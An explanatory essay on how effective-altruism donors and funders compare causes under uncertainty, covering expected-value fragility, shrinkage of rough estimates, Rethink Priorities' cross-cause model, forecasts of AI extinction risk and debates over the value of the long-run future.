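Suppose programme X achieves 100 units of good in one scenario, nothing in a second and −50 in a third, while programme Y achieves 30 in all of them. With credences of 60, 20 and 20 percent, X has an expected value of 50, which is higher than Y's 30. With credences of 30, 30 and 40 percent, X's expected value falls to 10, below Y's. An analyst who finds the two sets of credences equally plausible can average them, which gives X a value of 30, equal to Y's. Expected-value reasoning can therefore partly account for fragility if analysts include their doubts about the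 model, but it fails when nobody can defend any particular way of weighting the possibilities.

A commenter on *EAs should use less Bayesian reasoning* develops this point, arguing that when evidence is sparse and several models compete, a person may be entitled only to a range of probabilities, perhaps from one in a million to one half. If a project's chance of saving a million lives falls in that range, its expected value is anywhere from one life to 500,000, so we can't use expected value to rank it against a project certain to save 1,000. The commenter suggests choosing actions that look good on most assumptions, such as building capacity and keeping options open. Another participant replied that there isn't much reason to think those are robustly good either.

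The same discussion narrowed the rest of the dispute, since a Bayesian can accept several of the post's five reasons, including that people forecast badly and anchor on prominent guesses. The post's author later added that it would have been better to present them as reasons for less confidence in Bayesian estimates than as an attack on Bayesianism.

### Does refusing to quantify mean counting something as zero?

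The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell defended rough estimates in two posts in 2024. In one, he argues that trade-offs are unavoidable, so people who say that different goods "can't be precisely quantified" still have to choose between them. They usually choose by gut feeling, he argues, which tends to give no weight to things that lack emotional appeal. His example is farmed shrimp. He had given $1,000 to a charity that, by his rough estimate, prevents 500 hours of severe suffering per dollar. If that estimate were a hundred times too high, the charity would still prevent five hours per dollar, whereas a donor who dismisses the question gives nothing to help the shrimp.

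One reader replied that people who resist quantification often mean that past attempts to measure the good precisely have led to moral harm. People also weigh many things without numbers. A parent who turns down a job in another city for a child's sake hasn't valued the child's happiness at zero. Chappell's argument works best against comparisons of totals that leave something out, and against people who have never considered the matter.

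Beard and colleagues describe a case of the second kind. The researcher David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease how likely it was that a natural disease would kill a billion people. They disputed that it could happen. When he asked for a fundamental reason why it was impossible and had them imagine such a disease, all but one stopped claiming that it was. Asking for a number had revealed that they were implicitly putting the probability at zero.

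Another reader objected that Chappell had left out a third option. People who find estimates of an act's effects on the whole future hopelessly arbitrary can suspend judgement about those effects and decide on other grounds, such as a moral view that doesn't depend on them. This reader nonetheless agreed with Chappell about shrimp, where the effects seem less obscure. Someone else suspected that one could prove mathematically that any set of decisions implies numerical values. The best-known such theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that a consistent chooser acts as if maximising expected value. But it assumes that the chooser can rank any two options, which a person who suspends judgement denies.

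Titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the forum, made the more practical objection that many "quantified" analyses are intuitions with a number attached. Titotal thinks it is reasonable to prefer causes backed by reviews of randomised trials to causes backed by invented figures. Michael Dickens, another forum writer, replied that an intuition with a number is at least easier to criticise than one without. Chappell accepted that people should discount poorly supported estimates, and said he was arguing against the claim that some values can't be quantified even in principle. That concession makes his argument against leaving things out compatible with titotal's complaint about trusting guesses.

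In his other post, Chappell argues that numbers should inform judgement without replacing it, and he rejects the idea that people must either obey calculations or ignore them. If a rough calculation favours theft or murder, he says, people should suspect a mistake in it, as they would with a "proof" that 1 equals 0. *Doing EA Better* likewise asks people to combine quantification with other ways of thinking, so the two sides are closer in practice than their tone suggests.

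The two sides differ more over how to present an estimate. A reader complained that people repeat GiveWell's figure of about $5,500 per life saved by the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, without saying how uncertain it is. Chappell replied that a decision requires the best estimate, and that anyone who takes it as certain has misread it. Another reader compared the figure to a mechanic's estimate of $1,000, which prepares a customer for a bill of $1,200 but not $2,000. A third pointed out that "best estimate" is ambiguous, because with a 1 percent chance of saving 1,000 people, the most likely number saved is zero but the expected number is ten.

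Chappell is right about a donor who must choose immediately and cares only about expected value. A donor who could pay for more research first also needs the range. Beard and colleagues commend the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for stating how likely an outcome is and, separately, how confident its experts are in the finding. This lets readers see whether an estimate of 30 percent is well supported or a guess.

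## How does the bias affect comparisons between AI risk and other causes?

Quantification bias can favour either side in a comparison between AI risk and malaria nets. A donor who counts only benefits measured in trials will value work on AI risk at zero and so favour the nets. The bias can also favour AI risk if the donor treats a guessed probability of catastrophe as a precise estimate, because multiplying it by an enormous stake can give a very large expected benefit.

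Suppose spending $1 billion on AI safety reduces the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 800,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each. If the reduction is 0.0001 percentage points, it saves 8,000 lives at $125,000 each. Both reductions are invented, and there is no record of averted extinctions to check them against.

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* puts the average cost per life saved, on grants made from 2022 to 2024, at $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for malaria medicine, $4,500 for vaccination incentives and $5,500 for mosquito nets. AI safety is about four times as cost-effective as nets if it saves a life for $1,250, but only about 1/23 as cost-effective if it takes $125,000. To match nets, the $1 billion would have to save about 182,000 lives in expectation, which means cutting extinction risk by 0.0023 percentage points, or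 one chance in 44,000. Matching vitamin A supplements would take a cut of 0.0036 points.

The charity figures are also estimates. GiveWell calls its cost-effectiveness numbers "extremely rough", partly because they depend on judgments about whether a programme will work as well in practice as in a trial. On its podcast, GiveWell said vitamin A supplements cost between $1,000 and $8,500 per life saved, depending on the location. Even that range changes the break-even point by less than a factor of ten, whereas the two guesses about AI safety differ by a factor of a hundred.

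The comparison also leaves out future generations, which would strengthen the case for AI safety, and the chance that a project makes AI more dangerous, which would weaken it. Counting years of life instead of lives would also weaken it, since a child saved from malaria has more years ahead than the average person alive today.

### How far should a rough estimate shrink?

A donor could shrink the AI estimate to account for the weak evidence behind it. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) argues that ranking options by raw estimates is a mistake even when the estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. In its example, a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars is a better choice than one with three reviews averaging five stars, because three reviews are too few to show that a restaurant is exceptional.

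If the prior and the error are both normally distributed, the correction is:

adjusted value = m + [s² / (s² + e²)] × (x − m)

Here m is the prior mean, s the prior's standard deviation, x the estimate and e its standard error. Suppose that grants do 1 unit of good per dollar on average, with a standard deviation of 3. If a well-studied programme has an estimate of 8 with a standard error of 1, the adjusted estimate is 7.3. If a speculative programme has an estimate of 100 with a standard error of 30, the adjusted estimate is about 2. After the adjustment, the speculative programme looks less than a third as good as the well-studied one, rather than more than twelve times as good.

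GiveWell used the same reasoning to argue against donors who discount a wild estimate by a fixed percentage. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a claim of size X has a standard error that is also X. Someone who thinks the claim is 99.99 percent likely to be worthless still values it at 0.0001X, which is 100 if X is a million. Combining the claim with the prior instead gives X/(X² + 1), or about one millionth. On this model, an ungrounded claim is worth less as it becomes more extravagant.

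That result depends on the shape of the prior. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 3 makes a true value of 100 practically impossible, since it lies 33 standard deviations above the mean. But charities may differ by multiples, with a few doing a hundred times as much good as the typical one. Suppose the logarithm (base 10) of a grant's value is normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A value of 100 is then four standard deviations above the mean, which is rare but possible. If the estimates of 8 and 100 have errors of 0.1 and 0.5 on the log scale, they shrink to medians of about 7.4 and 10, so the speculative programme ranks higher. The gap is wider for expected values, which are about 7.6 and 13.9, because the average includes a small chance of a very large benefit.

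In a comment on GiveWell's post, Toby Ord, the philosopher who co-founded Giving What We Can, agreed that estimates need adjusting but denied that a normal or log-normal prior fits extreme cases. Another commenter, David Barry, started from an estimate of $100 per life for treating a parasitic disease and assumed that it described one of the best charities in the field. The typical charity would then save a life for $4,500 if 95 percent of such charities spanned four orders of magnitude in cost-effectiveness, or for $260 if they spanned only one.

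GiveWell itself said that donors can rarely state such priors reasonably, and it relied partly on intuition instead. Shrinkage is a sound reason to distrust the $1,250 figure, but the size of the adjustment depends on a guess about how widely causes differ.

### A model that compares the causes

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, published a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model in 2023. Users enter a range of values for each uncertain quantity. The model then draws 150,000 combinations of these values and calculates the benefit under each, in disability-adjusted life years averted per $1,000. For animals, the inputs include how many a campaign affects, how likely they are to be sentient and how much welfare they can have. For extinction, they include the yearly risk, how much a project changes it and how many people will live if humanity survives. By default, the model counts only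 the next 1,000 years.

The default AI project had a budget of $8 billion to $28 billion. Its designers gave it a 97.3 percent chance of having no effect and assumed that any effect had a 70 percent chance of being good. The table shows results from the launch version. The last column gives each project's lowest score under the model's various penalties for risk.

| Project | Expected benefit per $1,000 | Lowest score with risk penalties |
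|---|---|---|
| Grant at GiveWell's funding bar | 21 | 16 |
| Chicken welfare campaign | 719 | 221 |
| Group of biosecurity projects | 132 | 0 |
| Large AI safety project | 154 | −56 |

In the simulations, the AI project's expected value was about seven times that of the global health grant, but the project had no effect in more than 99.6 percent of runs. More than four-fifths of its expected value came from the most extreme 0.1 percent of outcomes. When the researchers modeled a much longer future, they needed billions of simulations, because 150,000 were too few to show whether the expected value of work on extinction risk was even positive.

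Rethink Priorities warned against treating these results as definitive. It said that entering a range instead of a single number can still "give us a false sense of confidence", because somebody has to choose the range's limits, and the extremes matter most. The model also treats its inputs as independent. If projects were instead more likely to backfire in futures where humanity spreads quickly through space, AI safety work could have a hugely negative expected value.

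In May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which uses a successor to this model to divide donations among funds for global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. The new model scored each fund under 14 worldviews, or sets of moral and empirical assumptions, and combined the results by nine methods. It also cut the value of work outside AI by 40 percent, because advanced AI might destroy or overtake whatever that work achieves. When a reader asked where the 40 percent came from, the organisation's chief executive replied that he had informally asked several people and then used his own judgement.

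Until someone asked, a donor could easily have mistaken the 40 percent discount for a research finding. The error might not have mattered much, because raising the discount to 90 percent gave AI safety little extra money. Attitudes to risk and diminishing returns had more influence. According to its *Methodology*, Rethink Priorities had by November 2026 given each fund its own multiplier for the effects of AI, which can be above or below 1, and reduced the combining methods to six. Worldviews can now also include discounts for benefits that may fade or whose long-run direction nobody can judge.

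Another reader worried that most of the research team came from animal welfare and catastrophic risk, because bias could affect the model through its many subjective inputs. The chief executive disputed this description of the team and asked critics to identify particular inputs they thought were wrong. Critics can do this because the inputs are published, but a reader who distrusts the overall pattern of choices may have trouble tracing the problem to any single input.

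Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* says that the final split of money can look more certain than it is, and that many similar splits would be as defensible. The organisation publishes a single split because a range doesn't determine where money should go. It is least confident about the division among catastrophic risks, where small changes in the share of extinction risk assigned to AI, pandemics and nuclear war can redirect much of the money.

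### How likely is an AI catastrophe?

Estimates of the extinction risk from AI vary widely. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from subject experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record of prediction. The superforecasters' median estimates were a 1 percent chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 0.38 percent chance of extinction caused by AI. The experts' medians were 6 and 3 percent. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the median estimate for the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5 percent, but more than a third of respondents gave at least 10 percent.

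Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, but some of the tournament's short-term questions have been resolved. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did, which is some reason to doubt their low estimates of AI risk. But predicting what AI can do is different from predicting whether it will kill everyone, and the institute found no clear link between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about extinction.

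The best-known figures are in Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six overall, one in ten from AI, one in thirty from engineered pandemics and one in a thousand from nuclear war. *Doing EA Better* says that such numbers anchor readers, so that when they think about AI's share of existential risk, they adjust too little from the first figure they saw.

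Dividing Ord's AI figure by his total gives AI a share of about 60 percent. The same rough division gives 38 percent for the superforecasters and 50 percent for the experts, although both groups were forecasting only extinction. The estimates of AI's share are therefore much closer than the estimates of the AI risk itself, for which Ord's figure is 26 times the superforecasters'. Anchoring could explain this, since many participants probably knew Ord's numbers, but so could shared evidence. Anchoring remains plausible but unproven without an experiment in which randomly chosen readers see different figures and then give their own.

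An anchored estimate could still mislead a donor. To match the bed nets, $1 billion of AI safety work would have to remove 1/4,400 of the AI risk if Ord's estimate of that risk is right, but 1/170 if the superforecasters' estimate is. Neither figure is an estimate of how much of the risk $1 billion would actually remove.

### Is a one percent credence enough?

Many advocates of work on AI risk think that most of its value lies in future generations. Chappell, who defends rough estimates in general, argues that even a sceptic should take this value seriously. The argument uses the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and will be safe for a very long time if it survives. If 8 quadrillion people would then live, cutting the risk by even 0.0001 percentage points would save 8 billion lives in expectation. A sceptic who gives these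 assumptions a 1 percent chance of being true should divide by 100, which leaves 80 million lives. At a cost of $1 billion, that is $12.50 per life.

Chappell describes dividing the estimated value of the future by 100 as "lopping off the last two zeros". The future would become negligible only if one's credence in the assumptions behind the estimate were near zero, and he considers it more reckless to be that confident they are false than to give them a small chance.

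This is close to the fixed discount that GiveWell rejected in 2011. Whether 1 percent is cautious depends on the assumed size of the future. In the discussion of Rethink Priorities' 2023 model, one commenter valued humanity's survival at the equivalent of 10⁷⁰ happy lives. Another replied that a population of 10 billion, each living a century, would reach that total only if the risk of extinction were about 10⁻⁶⁰ per century. The second commenter suggested that people struggle to tell such tiny probabilities apart and therefore give similar credences to futures that differ in size by a factor of 10²⁰. The first answered that most of the expected value lies in worlds with extremely low risk, even if those worlds are unlikely.

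The philosopher David Thorstad criticises the arithmetic behind such totals, notably in *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*. One mistake is to ignore the risks that later centuries will face. Suppose that every century carries the same extinction risk, r, and that each century humanity survives is worth v. Surviving this century is then worth v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v and so on, which adds up to v/r. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by f × r, so its value is:

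f × r × (v / r) = f × v

Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century of human life. If the risk is 20 percent per century and 8 billion people live in each century, cutting this century's risk by 0.0001 percentage points saves 40,000 lives at $25,000 each, which is more than it costs to save a life with bed nets.

Thorstad also objects to treating a one-off reduction in risk as if it were permanent. For humanity to have even a one-in-a-million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk would have to average less than about 1.4 in a million per century. Making this century safer does not achieve that by itself. He also criticises calculations that assume the population will grow as large as its environment allows, because people may choose to have fewer children.

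Chappell can accept the formula but deny that the risk stays constant. If the risk later falls to one in a million per century, survivors can expect about a million more centuries, and even a 1 percent credence in that outcome contributes 10,000 expected centuries. The dispute then depends on how much credence to give the time of perils hypothesis, on which risk is high now but will fall. Thorstad thinks the arguments for it are weak, but weak arguments alone don't justify a credence far below 1 percent.

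Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about decisions under deep uncertainty, recommends suspending judgement when we can't say whether an act makes the distant future better or worse in expectation. Larger stakes don't solve this problem. In the 2023 model's default settings, any effect of the AI project had a 70 percent chance of being good. If good and bad effects are equally large, the expected value of an effect is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times its size. But if any figure from 40 to 70 percent is defensible, the expected value ranges from −0.2 to 0.4 times its size. Multiplying by 8 quadrillion lives widens that range but leaves the sign unknown.

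Suspending judgement is a deliberate choice, unlike omission, and anyone who does so consistently must also suspend judgement about malaria nets, whose distant effects are also obscure. The case for suspending judgement is less persuasive when there is good reason to think that a particular project helps, for example because it finds a dangerous flaw in an AI system before release. DiGiovanni would still ask whether that reason covers all the project's later effects.

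### How large funders compare causes

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about 86 percent of roughly $34 million to AI in 2025, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, instead divides its money between worldviews. Its *Worldview Diversification* explains that the organization finds several worldviews plausible and none clearly better than the rest, though smaller donors may reasonably choose one.

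Within global health and related work, Coefficient Giving does use a common scale. Its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) reports that in July 2026 it raised that year's commitment from $175 million to $1 billion. It says it chose GiveWell mainly because this much funding should bring the two organisations' standards for grants closer together. As it expanded spending in this area, it also halved the return it requires, to a year of healthy life for every $100. It is expanding its AI work separately. AI affected the health budget mainly by giving Coefficient Giving a reason to spend sooner, since safe and powerful AI might make the world so much richer that aid does less good later.

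Estimates on a common scale can still disagree. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) describes how the two organisations checked samples of each other's grants. They nearly agreed about GiveWell's grants, but Coefficient Giving rated its own policy and research grants roughly three times as highly as GiveWell did. It gave equal weight to both sets of researchers and so raised its conversion factor from 1.18 to 1.6, which made GiveWell's programmes look better. One of its leaders sees some extra value in GiveWell's safer grants as a form of worldview diversification, while the other thinks the comparison of returns already captures their benefits.

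Dividing money between worldviews limits the damage from a wrong guess. If a funder compares all causes on a single scale, a cause whose value is estimated a hundred times too high can receive the whole budget until returns fall. If each worldview has a separate share, the same mistake misdirects only the shares of worldviews that rely on the estimate. Rethink Priorities favours methods based on bargaining between worldviews. These have a similar effect, since they prevent one worldview with enormous stakes from determining the whole budget. Somebody still has to decide how much weight each worldview gets, and Rethink Priorities says there is no clear-cut way to do so.
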